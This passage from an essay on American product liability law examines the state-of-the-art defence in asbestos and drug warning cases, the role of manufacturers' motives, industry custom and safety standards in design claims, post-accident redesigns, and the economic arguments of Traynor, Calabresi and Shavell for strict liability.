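Negligence covers what the manufacturer knew and what it should have known. Holman noted that the two scholars whose work *Phillips* drew on disagreed about what further knowledge to impute. Wade would impute only knowledge that existed when the product was sold. Keeton (1973), in *Product Liability and the Meaning of Defect*, would impute whatever is known by the time of the trial. The Oregon Supreme Court did not choose between them. Holman referred to "knowledge at the time the article was sold", but in the same sentence he assumed that the manufacturer knew of the risk that injured the claimant. He did not need to choose, since neither side suggested that the danger of flying boards was beyond the scientific knowledge of the time.

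Arizona's highest court appeared to choose hindsight in *Byrns v. Riddel* (1976), when it adopted a test that asked whether a reasonable manufacturer would go on selling the product, unchanged, knowing of the dangers "the trial just revealed". Henderson thought the risk-benefit test was strict because of this hindsight. If jurors may consider only what a manufacturer could foresee when it made the product, they are deciding whether it acted prudently, and "negligence by any other name is still negligence". Under *Byrns*, the company in his example would be liable despite its diligence. He accepted that the wording often makes no difference. An Arizona claimant had sued over an ice-making machine with an unguarded metal gate that came down like a guillotine, and the trial revealed nothing new because the danger was obvious from the start.

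Knowing about a danger is separate from being able to remove it, though lawyers use "state of the art" for both. An Arizona statute barred claimants from relying on technology developed after the sale. As Henderson read it, they could still use later discoveries about how likely and how serious the injury was. Under the New Jersey statute quoted in a model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts, a manufacturer is normally not liable for a design if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control, but it must raise this defence itself. The harder dispute concerns later knowledge of the danger, and most of it has arisen over warnings.

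### Asbestos and the state-of-the-art defence

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) went further than any other leading case. Pipefitters, electricians, power-company employees and the families of workers who had died sued the makers and distributors of asbestos products in six cases, which the court heard together. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so some of the exposure dated back to the 1930s. The workers complained that the products had carried no warning before the 1960s. The manufacturers raised the state-of-the-art defence, arguing that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. They said that until the 1960s American doctors believed asbestos endangered only people in textile mills, where the dust was much thicker.

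The workers disputed this, and a judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could be charged with knowledge from as early as the mid-1930s. Justice Pashman assumed that the manufacturers were right about the history and held that it did not matter. A manufacturer who says it could not have known is explaining why it was not to blame, and blame is irrelevant in strict liability. He added in a footnote that imputed knowledge is a legal fiction, another way of saying that the defendant's knowledge of the danger does not matter. He also borrowed Keeton's argument that if a company is liable for a risk "discoverable by some genius" but that it could not have discovered itself, it should not escape liability for an equal risk that no one could discover.

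Pashman then gave three policy reasons. The price of a product should include the cost of the injuries it causes, and manufacturers can insure against those injuries and pass the cost on to the people who benefit from the product. Liability would also encourage safety research, which partly determines the state of the art.

His remaining reason was that the defence would complicate trials. To establish what scientists could have known in a given year, each side would need experts in the history of science to speculate about tests that nobody had run. If the industry had spent too little on research, the jury would also have to decide what it would have discovered with a proper budget. Pashman doubted that jurors could understand the question and feared that they would consider instead whether the manufacturers were at fault.

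Two years later the same court retreated from that position in the case of Carol Ann Feldman. Feldman, born in 1960, had grey teeth because she had taken a tetracycline antibiotic as an infant and small child. Her father, a doctor, said he had given her Declomycin, made by Lederle, at various times from the autumn of 1960 to the end of 1963. Researchers had been publishing papers on tetracyclines in bones and teeth since 1956, but Lederle's expert said that the early ones concerned laboratory animals or cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses. Lederle proposed a warning about tooth discolouration to the Food and Drug Administration in November 1962, but Declomycin did not carry one until December 1963.

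In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), Justice Schreiber wrote that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". He reasoned that a court should therefore assume the manufacturer had only the knowledge that was reasonably available or obtainable when the product was sold. The judges confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances rather than overruling it, and said they would disagree with it as a general rule. Three of them had joined that earlier decision. They cited several of its critics, including Wade, whose test Pashman had quoted.

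Schreiber conceded that, under this standard, negligence and strict liability may be equivalent in warning cases. He kept two protections for claimants. First, a manufacturer has the duties of an expert, so it must keep up with the science and take account of complaints from doctors and customers, without waiting for a definitive study. Second, the manufacturer must prove that the information was unavailable, for much the same reason as in *Barker*. Shifting the burden of proof also partly answers Pashman's worry about trials, although experts must still argue about what was knowable in 1960.

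Feldman got a new trial. Lederle knew about the discolouration by the end of 1962 and kept selling the drug without a warning for another year.

### California's compromise

Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near men installing and removing asbestos insulation, and later developed lung disease. Before his trial, the judge refused to let the manufacturers he sued present evidence that the danger had been unknowable. The manufacturers then argued that, without this defence, it would be unfair to let Anderson claim that they should have warned him. The judge agreed to exclude that claim and gave no reasons. The jury considered only the design and found no defect, and the judge then ordered a new trial.

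The California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) let the new trial go ahead and allowed both the warning claim and the defence. Justice Panelli asked, "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" He reasoned that a warning, unlike a design, tells somebody something, so a court cannot judge it without considering what there was to tell. Most states already required that the danger be known or knowable. Panelli counted only a small minority that did not, citing decisions from Louisiana, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Washington as well as *Beshada*. European law has a comparable development-risk defence.

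Panelli did not let the manufacturer argue that its silence was reasonable. If a company's own tests showed that a substance was safe but other scientists had found it dangerous, the company might reasonably trust its own results and give no warning, and it might then win a negligence case. Under strict liability it has "no such leeway". It is liable if the best generally recognised science of the time showed the danger and the missing warning made the product unsafe, because users should have been able to decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

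Justice Mosk, who wrote separately, thought the difference between strict liability and negligence was often too small to matter, since under both theories the claimant wins only if the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger. He suggested that the court might treat warning cases as negligence. Failing that, he would have barred state-of-the-art evidence whenever the claimant could prove that the manufacturer actually knew of the danger. Mosk was right that the two theories overlap in most cases, but they differ in Panelli's example of a company that looked at the evidence, formed a sensible opinion and turned out to be wrong.

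The majority left open whether state-of-the-art evidence is admissible in design claims. Justice Broussard, who agreed with the result, thought it might be irrelevant where the claimant relies only on consumer expectations. A buyer who reasonably expects a product to be safe is disappointed whether or not anyone could have foreseen the problem.

The rules differ in which dangers they count against a manufacturer:

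| Rule | A danger counts if |
|---|---|
| Negligence | the manufacturer knew of it or should have known |
| New Jersey warnings after *Feldman* | it was reasonably knowable at the time of sale; the manufacturer must prove that it was not |
| California warnings after *Anderson* | science knew of it or could have known at the time of sale, however reasonable the manufacturer's silence |
| Wade's test | knowledge of it existed at the time of sale |
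| Keeton's test, *Byrns* and *Beshada* | it is known by the time of the trial |
| Consumer expectations, in Broussard's view | it makes the product less safe than consumers expect, whatever anyone knew |

### Is hindsight fair?

Manufacturers object that judging them in hindsight makes them pay for failing to do the impossible. The company in Henderson's example did everything anyone could ask, and a rule that still holds it liable seems to treat it as a wrongdoer. Pashman replied that holding a manufacturer strictly liable does not accuse it of wrongdoing: "We are not saying what defendants should have done." Somebody has to bear the cost of the blindness. The patient could not have foreseen it either and, unlike the company, did not profit from selling the drug.

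This answers the charge of blame, but it could justify far more than Pashman wanted. A patient hurt by a good drug is just as innocent, and the company has profited just as much. Only the requirement of a defect keeps hindsight from leading to absolute liability, and that requirement still limits liability for designs considerably. If a vaccine prevents a fatal disease and nobody can make it safer, a seller who knew of a rare and serious side effect would sell it anyway, so imputing that knowledge does not make the vaccine's design defective.

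The requirement limits liability much less for warnings. *Beshada* itself pointed out that a warning usually makes a product safer "at virtually no added cost", so once a new danger comes to light, almost every product sold without a warning about it will look defective in hindsight. The manufacturers' complaint that they would become insurers of their products is much stronger here than it is for designs, which may be why the courts in *Feldman* and *Anderson* retreated over warnings.

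Keeton's argument about the genius is less persuasive than it first appears. It shows that whether a danger was knowable is a different question from whether the company was careless. Someone who thinks companies should pay only for dangers they had a fair chance of finding can accept this and still conclude that the company should not pay in either case.

There is also a practical objection about insurance. In a 1983 article that Panelli quoted in *Anderson*, Wade asked how an insurer could set a premium for a hazard that nobody can know about, and whether it would offer cover at all. The asbestos manufacturers had similarly argued to the New Jersey Supreme Court that if no one can predict which product will turn out to be dangerous, the public will bear the cost through higher premiums for everything. Pashman saw "some truth" in this but thought spreading the cost was better than leaving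 it with the victims. He added that the manufacturers had not explained why spreading the cost should work better for dangers that were merely unknown to them than for dangers that were unknowable. One explanation is that a company can investigate a knowable danger and then price it, but can only guess at an unknowable one. Wade's objection therefore seems right about the price of any particular product, but it does not show that victims are better placed to carry the loss.

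Dangers that a manufacturer could not have discovered may be uncommon. In *Beshada* the judges assumed for the sake of argument that the danger was undiscoverable, and in *Feldman* they remarked that other information might have alerted the asbestos makers early on. Lederle had proposed a warning a year before it gave one, and Kimwood was already fitting safety devices to its smaller sanders.

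## Why the manufacturer's reasons are not a defence

A manufacturer that knows about a danger and sells the product anyway usually has reasons, and it will want to explain them at trial. Whether they help depends on whether they concern its motives, the way it reached its decision, or the merits of that decision.

### Three things called reasoning

A manufacturer's motives and beliefs are those of the people who chose the design, who may have sincerely believed the machine was safe or may have wanted to save money. The decision process is how they made the choice, including the tests they ran, the experts they consulted, the committee that reviewed the drawings and the industry custom they followed. The merits of the trade-off are separate from both, and depend on whether the chosen design was better than the alternatives, given what each would cost and how many injuries it would prevent.

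Under strict liability, neither good motives nor a good process excuses a defective design. A manufacturer can avoid liability on the merits of the design's trade-offs, because the jury weighs those merits under the risk-benefit test. In *Barker*, Lull defended the loader's lack of seat belts by arguing that they would slow an operator's escape, and the jury had to consider that argument. Evidence that Lull's engineers had spent a year thinking about seat belts would not have shown whether the loader was better without them.

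Witnesses often mix an account of how the manufacturer chose a design with claims about the design itself. An engineer might testify, "We considered a guard and rejected it because it would jam." Only the claim that a guard would jam bears on whether the machine is defective, and the manufacturer needs evidence that it is true.

The argument for ignoring motives and process has three premises:

1. A manufacturer is liable for a design because the product was in a defective condition and that condition caused an injury.
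2. Whether the product was in that condition depends on its dangers, its usefulness, the available alternatives and what users expect of it.
3. Those facts are the same whatever the manufacturer thought and however it made its decision.

It follows that the manufacturer's thinking cannot remove its liability.

The first premise restates section 402A, and Tobriner wrote in *Barker* that the jury "must focus on the product, not on the manufacturer's conduct". Critics attack the second premise because deciding which alternatives and dangers count may require asking what a reasonable manufacturer would have done. The third is hard to deny, since an unguarded blade causes the same injury whoever approved it. Careful thought still helps a manufacturer because it usually leads to a safer machine, which is easier to defend.

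### Three firms selling the same machine

In the earlier hypothetical, guards for a cutting machine would cost $2 million to add, cost customers $1.5 million in slower work, and prevent $4 million in injuries. Suppose three firms sell identical machines in equal numbers, all without guards.

The careful firm studies the question for a year, running tests, consulting surgeons and paying outside engineers to check its work. It reasonably but wrongly estimates that guards would prevent only $3 million of injuries, less than the $3.5 million they would cost in total, so it leaves them off. At the thoughtless firm, a designer copies an old drawing and nobody considers guards. The cynical firm knows the true figure from accident reports on an earlier model. It calculates that only a quarter of the injured workers' losses will lead to a successful claim, so it expects to pay out $1 million and decides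 to save the $2 million.

If the jury uses the true figure, all three machines are defective, because guards would have prevented $4 million of injuries for $3.5 million. A worker who loses a finger has the same claim for compensation whichever firm made the machine. The careful firm can call its engineers to defend their estimate, but their care is no defence if the jury finds that the true figure was $4 million. The cynical firm may also have to pay punitive damages.

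Now suppose the slowdown costs $2.5 million instead. Guards would cost more than they save, so none of the machines is defective under the risk-benefit test. The cynical firm made the same calculation as before, yet it has a good defence to the design claim. Supporters of strict liability mention this result less often, but it follows from the same premises, under which a manufacturer's reasons, good or bad, do not affect whether a design is defective.

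Negligence law could treat the three firms differently. On the original figures, if $3 million was the best estimate a reasonable firm could have made, the careful firm did nothing wrong. The thoughtless firm would probably escape liability too, because considering guards would have led it to the same estimate and the same machine. The cynical firm would lose because it knew the estimate was wrong. Three workers with the same injury from the same machine would get different results because of how the firms made their decisions years earlier. That makes sense if the purpose of the law is to assign blame, but much less sense if it is to decide whether the product should have had a guard.

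### Stability control in *Kim v. Toyota*

At trial, much of the evidence about the trade-off comes from the people who made it, so jurors also hear about their motives and methods. In April 2010 William Kim was driving a 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup down a mountain road in the rain. He said an oncoming vehicle crossed into his lane. He steered right, then left, then right again, lost control and went over a cliff. The accident left him quadriplegic.

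Kim's truck did not have vehicle stability control, a system that brakes a wheel to correct the vehicle when it turns more or less sharply than the driver is steering. Toyota offered the system on the Tundra only in an optional package, and Kim and his wife claimed that it should have been standard. They dropped their negligence claim before trial, and the jury considered the truck's design under the risk-benefit test.

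One of the plaintiffs' experts estimated that stability control would have cost Toyota about $300 to $350 a truck. At $350, fitting it to 10,000 trucks would cost $3.5 million, which would be worthwhile if it prevented injuries costing more than that and had no other drawbacks. Two other experts said the system would have kept Kim on the road. Toyota's experts replied that Kim had been speeding in poor conditions. They added that the system helps a vehicle go where its wheels are pointing, and that Kim pointed them at the embankment when he steered left.

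The Kims also called Sandy Lobenstein, Toyota's product planning manager, to explain why stability control was optional. Toyota had put it on Lexus models in the 1990s and made it standard on some sport-utility vehicles in 2001 and 2004. One of its engineers had recommended making it standard on the 2005 Tundra. But Toyota's market research indicated that pickup buyers were sensitive to price and uninterested in stability control, and no competitor offered it on a pickup, even as an option. Lobenstein also testified, when Toyota's lawyers questioned him, that manufacturers usually phase in expensive new technology by selling it as an option first. The Kims argued that Toyota knew pickups could lose control much as sport-utility vehicles do, and left the system off because it saw no competitive advantage in including it.

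The jury found no design defect. The Kims appealed, arguing that the jurors should not have heard what other manufacturers did. The Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corporation* (2018). Justice Kruger wrote that Toyota's actual reasons were "not dispositive" of whether the Tundra was objectively as safe as it should have been, but that the jury could consider them as evidence about the design. The jurors could therefore have believed everything the Kims said about Toyota's commercial motives and still found for Toyota, just as a jury could find for the cynical firm when guards are not worth their cost.

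Evidence about competitors was more controversial. Kruger distinguished industry custom, "what *is* done", from the state of the art, "what *can* be done". California's appeal courts had usually kept evidence of custom out of design cases. In *Titus v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* (1979), a boy was hurt playing on an oil-well pump that had no guard, and the jury heard that manufacturers customarily sold guards as an optional extra. The appeal court thought jurors had probably concluded that a pump without a guard was acceptable because everyone sold it that way. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another vehicle hit it from behind, Ford wanted the jury to consider how far the Pinto matched the average quality of other cars. The judge refused, and the appeal court upheld the refusal. A 2012 decision, however, let the manufacturer of a hotel bathtub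 rely on trade standards for its anti-slip coating.

Kruger allowed evidence of industry custom for a limited purpose. The party offering it must show that competitors' choices can reasonably be taken to reflect "legitimate, independent research and practical experience" in balancing safety, cost and function. A manufacturer may not use custom simply to show that it was "acting no worse than its competitors". A judge can still exclude the evidence if it is too likely to mislead, and on a timely request must tell jurors how they may use it. Kruger repeated Hand's warning from *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole industry may lag behind.

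The distinction is sensible, but *Kim* is not a very convincing example of it. If competitors left stability control off because buyers did not want to pay for it, their decision is weak evidence of how many injuries the feature would have prevented. Toyota's lawyer told the jury that if every pickup without standard stability control was defective, there were "a lot of ticking time bombs out there". The lower appeal court had called this a prime example of irrelevant custom evidence, since every manufacturer may be selling an unsafe product. Kruger thought the court slightly overstated this, because the jury had also heard how safety affects the development of new vehicles.

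In a separate opinion, Justice Dato agreed with Kruger about the result but was more sceptical of the evidence. He compared presenting it to telling jurors that a product had won the Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval without telling them the criteria. He would have required an instruction that a product can be defective even if its manufacturer acted like any other reasonable manufacturer. Dato thought the trial judge was wrong to give no limiting instruction, but that the error probably didn't change the verdict.

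Kruger had defended the rule as even-handed, since claimants can also point out that a product lacks a feature its competitors have. Dato answered that the two kinds of evidence are not equivalent, because other companies' use of a safety feature shows that it is practicable, but its absence from their products does not show that a product is safe enough without it. This seems right, although the absence may be weak evidence that the feature is hard to make or costs too much.

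### Safety standards in *Sullivan v. Werner*

Pennsylvania has taken a stricter approach. Michael Sullivan, a carpenter, fell when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold collapsed. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform to the frame. Sullivan claimed that the design was defective because a user could accidentally rotate the pins off the platform during normal work.

An expert for the manufacturer, Werner, would have testified that most manufacturers used the same kind of pin. He would also have said that the scaffold complied with the rules of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body. The judge excluded any mention of these standards. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all.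 They then asked to examine a scaffold, so the defence lawyers covered its certification stickers with exhibit stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

Justice Mundy (2023), in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, upheld the judge's ruling. She reasoned that compliance with a standard shows that the manufacturer took care and that some organisation would approve of the product, neither of which matters under the risk-utility test. A manufacturer can presumably still present evidence about the features that make its product comply. On this view, Werner could have told the jury how much force it took to turn the pins, but not that they met ANSI's standard.

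Only two of the other five justices joined Mundy's opinion, so it is a plurality opinion and not binding precedent. Justice Donohue cast the fourth vote for Sullivan on narrower grounds. She agreed that it is irrelevant whether a manufacturer designed its product the way others in the industry did. But she thought a standard might be relevant if the manufacturer could connect it to one of the factors the jury must weigh, such as the cost of a safer design. Werner had not done this, and had not even given the trial judge the text of the standards.

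To show what a judge would need to know, Donohue described an ANSI standard for ladders that had come up in another case. A trade association of ladder manufacturers and suppliers paid to develop it. A committee of manufacturers, users and others wrote it, with no group holding more than a third of the seats. The standard is based on existing designs, and manufacturers check their own compliance. Such a standard may reflect careful safety research or little more than industry custom.

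The two dissenting justices thought jurors should hear the evidence. According to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court affirms ban on industry and government standards evidence* (2024), they objected partly that the ban was unfair, because claimants may tell the jury that a product violated a standard while manufacturers may not say that theirs complied. The Restatement (Third) treats government safety rules more evenly. A product that breaks an applicable rule is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce, while compliance counts in the manufacturer's favour, though the product can still be found defective.

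Most states let juries hear about compliance. Werner counted at least 45 of them, plus the District of Columbia, and Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* finds only one other state on Pennsylvania's side. Sullivan's lawyers counted only fourteen other states whose highest courts allow the evidence in some circumstances. Spilman, another law firm, points out that the question may return because the court now has seven justices.

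Even in Pennsylvania, a manufacturer can use compliance to defend against a negligence claim, which gives claimants a reason to drop that claim and rely on strict liability alone. Sullivan withdrew his negligence claim at trial.

Kruger and Mundy agreed that following custom or meeting a standard does not excuse a defective design. They disagreed about whether jurors can hear such evidence without treating it as an excuse. Mundy's rule is safer against that risk, but it leaves jurors with no engineering training to judge a latch without knowing what anyone outside the courtroom considers adequate. Donohue's approach seems better. If a manufacturer can show that the people who wrote a standard weighed the same dangers and costs as the jury, their conclusion is worth hearing. Otherwise, the standard shows only that others made the same choice.

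### Improvements made after the accident

Claimants also try to use a manufacturer's reasoning against it. If the company redesigned its product after an accident, a jury may take that as an admission that the old design was bad.

In November 1964 Darrell Ault was a passenger in an International Harvester Scout when it plunged 500 feet into a canyon. The Scout had been travelling at only 10 to 15 miles an hour on a dry road. Neither Ault nor the driver could remember what happened. The gearbox was broken, and Ault's experts said its aluminium had failed from metal fatigue. International Harvester said the gearbox had broken when the Scout hit the canyon floor. In 1967 the company began making the gearbox from malleable iron, which was stronger. The jury heard about the change and awarded Ault $700,000.

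A California statute excluded evidence of later safety measures if a claimant offered it to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester Co*, Justice Mosk (1974) held that the statute did not apply, because a strict liability claim does not require proof of either. The statute's purpose was to avoid discouraging repairs. Mosk thought that admitting such evidence might realistically discourage a landowner from repairing a hole in the pavement, but not a company selling tens of thousands of vehicles from fixing a defect. He reasoned that such a company would not leave a dangerous gearbox in production, and risk many more lawsuits, to keep one piece of evidence out of an earlier case.

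Justice Clark dissented. He wrote that manufacturers often change a product to make it cheaper, more efficient or easier to sell, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes every year. He argued that jurors who hear about only one of these changes may give it far too much weight.

Federal courts follow the opposite rule from California. Since 1997, *Rule 407* (2010) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has excluded later safety measures as proof of a defect in a product or its design. Some states have the same rule. Indiana's, for example, is *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014), and North Dakota changed its rule in 2000 to follow the federal one. The official notes to the federal rule give two reasons. One is that a later precaution is not really an admission, because, as an English judge put it in 1869, "the world gets wiser as it gets older". The more important reason, according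 to the notes, is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

The federal exclusion covers only changes made after the accident, so a jury may hear about an improvement the manufacturer introduced between the sale and the injury. A claimant may also use a redesign made after the accident for other purposes, such as proving that the safer design was feasible, if the manufacturer disputes that.

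The federal rule fits the argument for strict liability better than *Ault* does. The manufacturer's decision to change the gearbox three years later could not make the Scout that went into the canyon defective, because it did not change that Scout's gearbox. The new gearbox could at most help to show that iron was a workable alternative. A claimant in federal court can use it for that purpose when the point is in dispute, but cannot invite the jury to treat the change as an admission that the old gearbox was defective. Mosk may still have been right that large manufacturers would improve their products under either rule.

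### Is design liability really negligence?

The most serious objection to the argument is that design claims already depend on the manufacturer's fault. *Unmasking the Test for Design Defect* examines whether courts can rationally eliminate fault from design cases, and its subtitle describes the law as moving from negligence to strict liability and back.

Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) gives the objection its clearest support. It requires a reasonable alternative design and counts only foreseeable risks. Deciding whether an alternative is reasonable involves roughly the comparison Hand made in *Carroll Towing*, and a risk is foreseeable if a competent manufacturer should have discovered it. A design is therefore defective if it leaves out a precaution that a reasonable manufacturer, knowing what it should have known, would have taken, which is also a fair definition of negligent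 design.

Common sense also supports the objection. People at the company decide to leave the guard off a machine, and when the jury finds the design defective, it is hard to see what it has rejected except their decision. A Pennsylvania judge wrote in 2003 that in design cases the product's character and the manufacturer's conduct are "largely inseparable", and according to JD Supra, the dissenters in *Sullivan* relied on that remark. The wording of the Restatement (Third) supports the objection too, because it says that a manufacturing defect exists "even though all possible care was exercised" but includes no such phrase in its definition of a design defect.

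If the objection is right, the second premise is false or at least misleading. Whether a product is defective would depend partly on what its manufacturer ought to have known and done, so evidence that the manufacturer took care could matter.

Kruger accepted much of this in *Kim*. She agreed that the risk-benefit test resembles negligence and that juries hear mostly the same evidence under both. But following *Barker*, she wrote that in strict liability the evidence bears on the condition of the product, not on how reasonably the manufacturer behaved. This reply is weak by itself, because if both approaches always led to the same verdict, it would hardly matter which one the jury thought it was applying.

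Negligence and strict liability do not always lead to the same verdict. A careful firm whose reasonable estimate turned out to be wrong would win in negligence but lose under *Barker*, where the jury decides "through hindsight" whether the design contained too much preventable danger. Courts can reach the same result by imputing knowledge of the danger to the manufacturer, as in *Phillips*. The burden of proof also differs in California, where a manufacturer must justify its design but a negligence defendant does not have to justify its conduct. In *Sullivan*, Mundy also based the separation on Pennsylvania's policy that companies that profit from selling a product should bear the risk of the injuries it causes.

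In states that follow section 2(b), the critics still seem to be largely right that liability for designs is really negligence, because the section limits the jury to foreseeable risks and leaves the burden of proof with the claimant.

That concession weakens the argument less than it may appear to, because negligence is also an objective standard, and courts held Menlove and the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* to it. Hand's formula does not depend on how long the owner thought about the question. If design liability became negligence everywhere, good motives would still be no defence. A good decision process would help only a manufacturer like the careful firm, which took reasonable steps and still got the wrong answer.

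### What survives under section 2(b)

Section 2(b) does not mention the manufacturer's motives or decision process. A firm cannot defend its machine by showing that it held a year of meetings, nor does it lose merely because it held none.

The careful firm's study may still help it, because only foreseeable risks count. The firm can argue that if a year of competent testing did not reveal the additional $1 million of injuries, nobody could have foreseen them. The cynical firm's accident reports suggest the opposite, since they show that at least one manufacturer did know, and a claimant suing the careful firm could try to use them as evidence. On the most natural reading of section 2(b), a risk is either foreseeable or unforeseeable for everyone who sells the same machine at the same time, so the three firms should still win or lose together. In practice they might not, because each jury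 would hear different evidence.

Industry custom works similarly. According to the official comment to section 2, which Kruger quoted in *Kim*, a claimant may find it difficult to prove that anyone could have adopted a safer design if the manufacturer's was the safest in use. The manufacturer may therefore show what the rest of the industry was doing, but the jury need not treat this as decisive.

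Indiana and North Carolina require proof of carelessness in design claims, so how carefully a firm chose its design is part of the claim. The careful firm would probably win there, but good intentions alone would not be enough.

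## Why the burden of testing falls on the manufacturer

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola from a case into a refrigerator when the fourth one exploded in her hand. The explosion left a five-inch cut that severed blood vessels, nerves and muscles. A restaurant employee threw away the broken bottle. Her lawyers told the trial judge that they could not show any specific carelessness by the bottler, the Coca Cola Bottling Company of Fresno, so they relied entirely on *res ipsa loquitur*.

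In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), where much of the evidence was about testing, the majority of the California Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict for Escola on the ground of negligence. An engineer for the glass manufacturer said that the company tested about one in every 600 new bottles by holding it for a minute at 450 pounds per square inch, when the normal pressure was under 50. He called the manufacturer's tests "pretty near" infallible. But the bottler also refilled used bottles, which it checked only by eye. Chief Justice Gibson wrote that if used bottles developed hidden flaws, the bottler had to test them before refilling them, and that it should not reuse them if testing was not commercially practicable.

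Justice Traynor agreed with the result but thought negligence should not have mattered. He proposed what he called "absolute liability", though only for defective products, and nineteen years later made it California law in *Greenman*.

### Traynor's reasons

Traynor began with prevention, writing that a manufacturer "can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others" and that the public cannot. This is a good reason to make manufacturers pay for carelessness, but it is less clear why they should pay when they have been careful. If a bottler has already taken every precaution that is worth its cost, a further threat of liability will not make it take more. Economists later answered this objection by pointing to decisions that a negligence trial rarely examines, including how much a company sells and how hard it looks for dangers.

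He then argued that the cost of an injury can be an "overwhelming misfortune" for one person, but that a manufacturer can insure against it and recover the premium through its prices. The jury awarded Escola $2,900, which would add less than a third of a cent to the price of each bottle if spread over a million bottles. Victims can sometimes insure themselves, and may do so more cheaply than a manufacturer can, but Escola's own cover was poor. *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, a later account of the case, reports that workers' compensation had paid her $42.60, less than her medical expenses and lost wages.

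Loss spreading cannot explain why the law requires a defect, because a manufacturer could spread the cost of every kitchen accident across the price of its knives, whether or not the knives were defective. Diamond (1983), in *Eliminating the Defect in Design Strict Products Liability Theory*, argued that courts should stop trying to define a defective design and base liability on foreseeable injury and the spreading of risk. American courts have not gone that far. Judges also regularly justify this kind of liability by appealing to fairness, as Keating observes in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*.

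Traynor's remaining argument was about proof. The Fresno bottler had shown that it regulated the gas pressure and inspected the glass at several stages. Someone in Escola's position could hardly contradict this, because she knew nothing about the bottling process and no longer had the bottle. Juries often found for such claimants anyway, and Traynor thought it "needlessly circuitous" to call that negligence. The law of warranty already reached a similar result indirectly. The customer could recover from the retailer, who was strictly liable even though it could not test the product, and the retailer could then recover from the wholesaler or manufacturer.

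Other courts adopted this reasoning for designs. New York's highest court wrote in 1983 that a manufacturer is liable even for a danger it did not know about because it is "in the superior position to discover any design defects". Tietz (1993) cites that decision in *Strict Products Liability, Design Defects and Corporate Decision-Making*, but argues that manufacturers know the risks of their designs in all but the rarest cases and often choose the riskier design without a good reason. Richard Epstein, whom Tietz cites as an opponent, had objected that courts cannot simply assume such knowledge. If Tietz is right, imputing knowledge mostly saves claimants from proving what the company already knew. Where a company does not know of a danger, the rule instead gives it a reason to find out.

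### Who is best placed to decide

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier task for judges than applying Hand's formula, under which the injurer pays if it could have prevented the accident for less than the expected loss. They also considered the reverse formula, under which the injurer pays unless the victim could have prevented the accident for less than that loss. Under both versions, the court has to estimate the cost of the precaution and compare it with the danger.

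Under the test that Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred, the court decides only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The court does not make the comparison itself. The party it identifies, which they called the cheapest cost avoider, bears the loss. If that party has made the comparison badly, it pays more than it needed to and has a reason to do better next time.

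For the cutting machine without a guard, the court would ask whether the manufacturer or the injured worker was better able to estimate what a guard costs, how much it slows the work and how many injuries it prevents, and to change the machine. The court would not need those figures itself. The manufacturer had the drawings, the accident reports and control of the production line. If paying for the injuries cost less than adding the guard, the manufacturer would leave the guard off and pay for them.

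American law on design defects adopts only part of this idea. Under the risk-benefit test, the jury redoes the manufacturer's comparison of risks and benefits, and a manufacturer that got it right is not liable. But *Barker*'s rule on the burden of proof has a similar effect in close cases, because the manufacturer is liable unless it can show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

The cheapest cost avoider can be hard to identify. A factory owner may know more than the manufacturer about how fast workers feed a machine, while the manufacturer knows more about how the machine behaves at that speed. The court must also compare the parties' abilities to learn about a danger and to act on it, and the party that knows most may be unable to change anything. Still, a judge can often tell who was better placed to study a danger without knowing what the study would have found, so the approach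 is especially useful for dangers that nobody has investigated.

### Care, price and quantity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules in a mathematical model. He distinguished the care a seller takes with each unit from its level of activity, which for a seller means how many units it sells. Let *x* be the level of care, *c(x)* the cost of producing a unit with that much care, and *l(x)* the accident losses to be expected from that unit. The best level of care is the one that minimises

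c(x) + l(x).

Customers should then buy a unit only if it is worth at least that total to them. The model assumes that sellers compete, that everyone is risk-neutral (indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss), and that lawsuits cost nothing. It also assumes that courts can tell whether a seller took proper care.

Under these assumptions, both rules lead sellers to take the right care. A strictly liable seller pays for both care and accidents, so it minimises their total cost. Under negligence, a seller takes the required care to avoid paying damages. But the rules lead to different prices. Suppose a carefully made machine costs $100 to produce and causes $20 of injuries on average. Under strict liability it sells for $120. Under negligence it sells for $100, because a careful seller does not pay for the remaining accidents. A customer who values the machine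 at $110 will therefore buy it only under negligence. If the injuries fall on strangers, that sale costs society $120 for a machine worth $110 to the customer.

If the victims are customers, the result depends on what they know about the risk. A customer who knows that the risk amounts to $20 will add that to the price and decide not to buy the machine, but one who puts it at only $5 will buy it. In Shavell's results below, which cover accidents between sellers and customers where only the seller's care matters, "efficient" means that sellers take the right care and customers buy the right amount.

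| What customers know | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of each seller's product | efficient | efficient | efficient |
| Only the average risk | efficient | efficient | inefficient |
| Not even the average risk | efficient | inefficient | inefficient |

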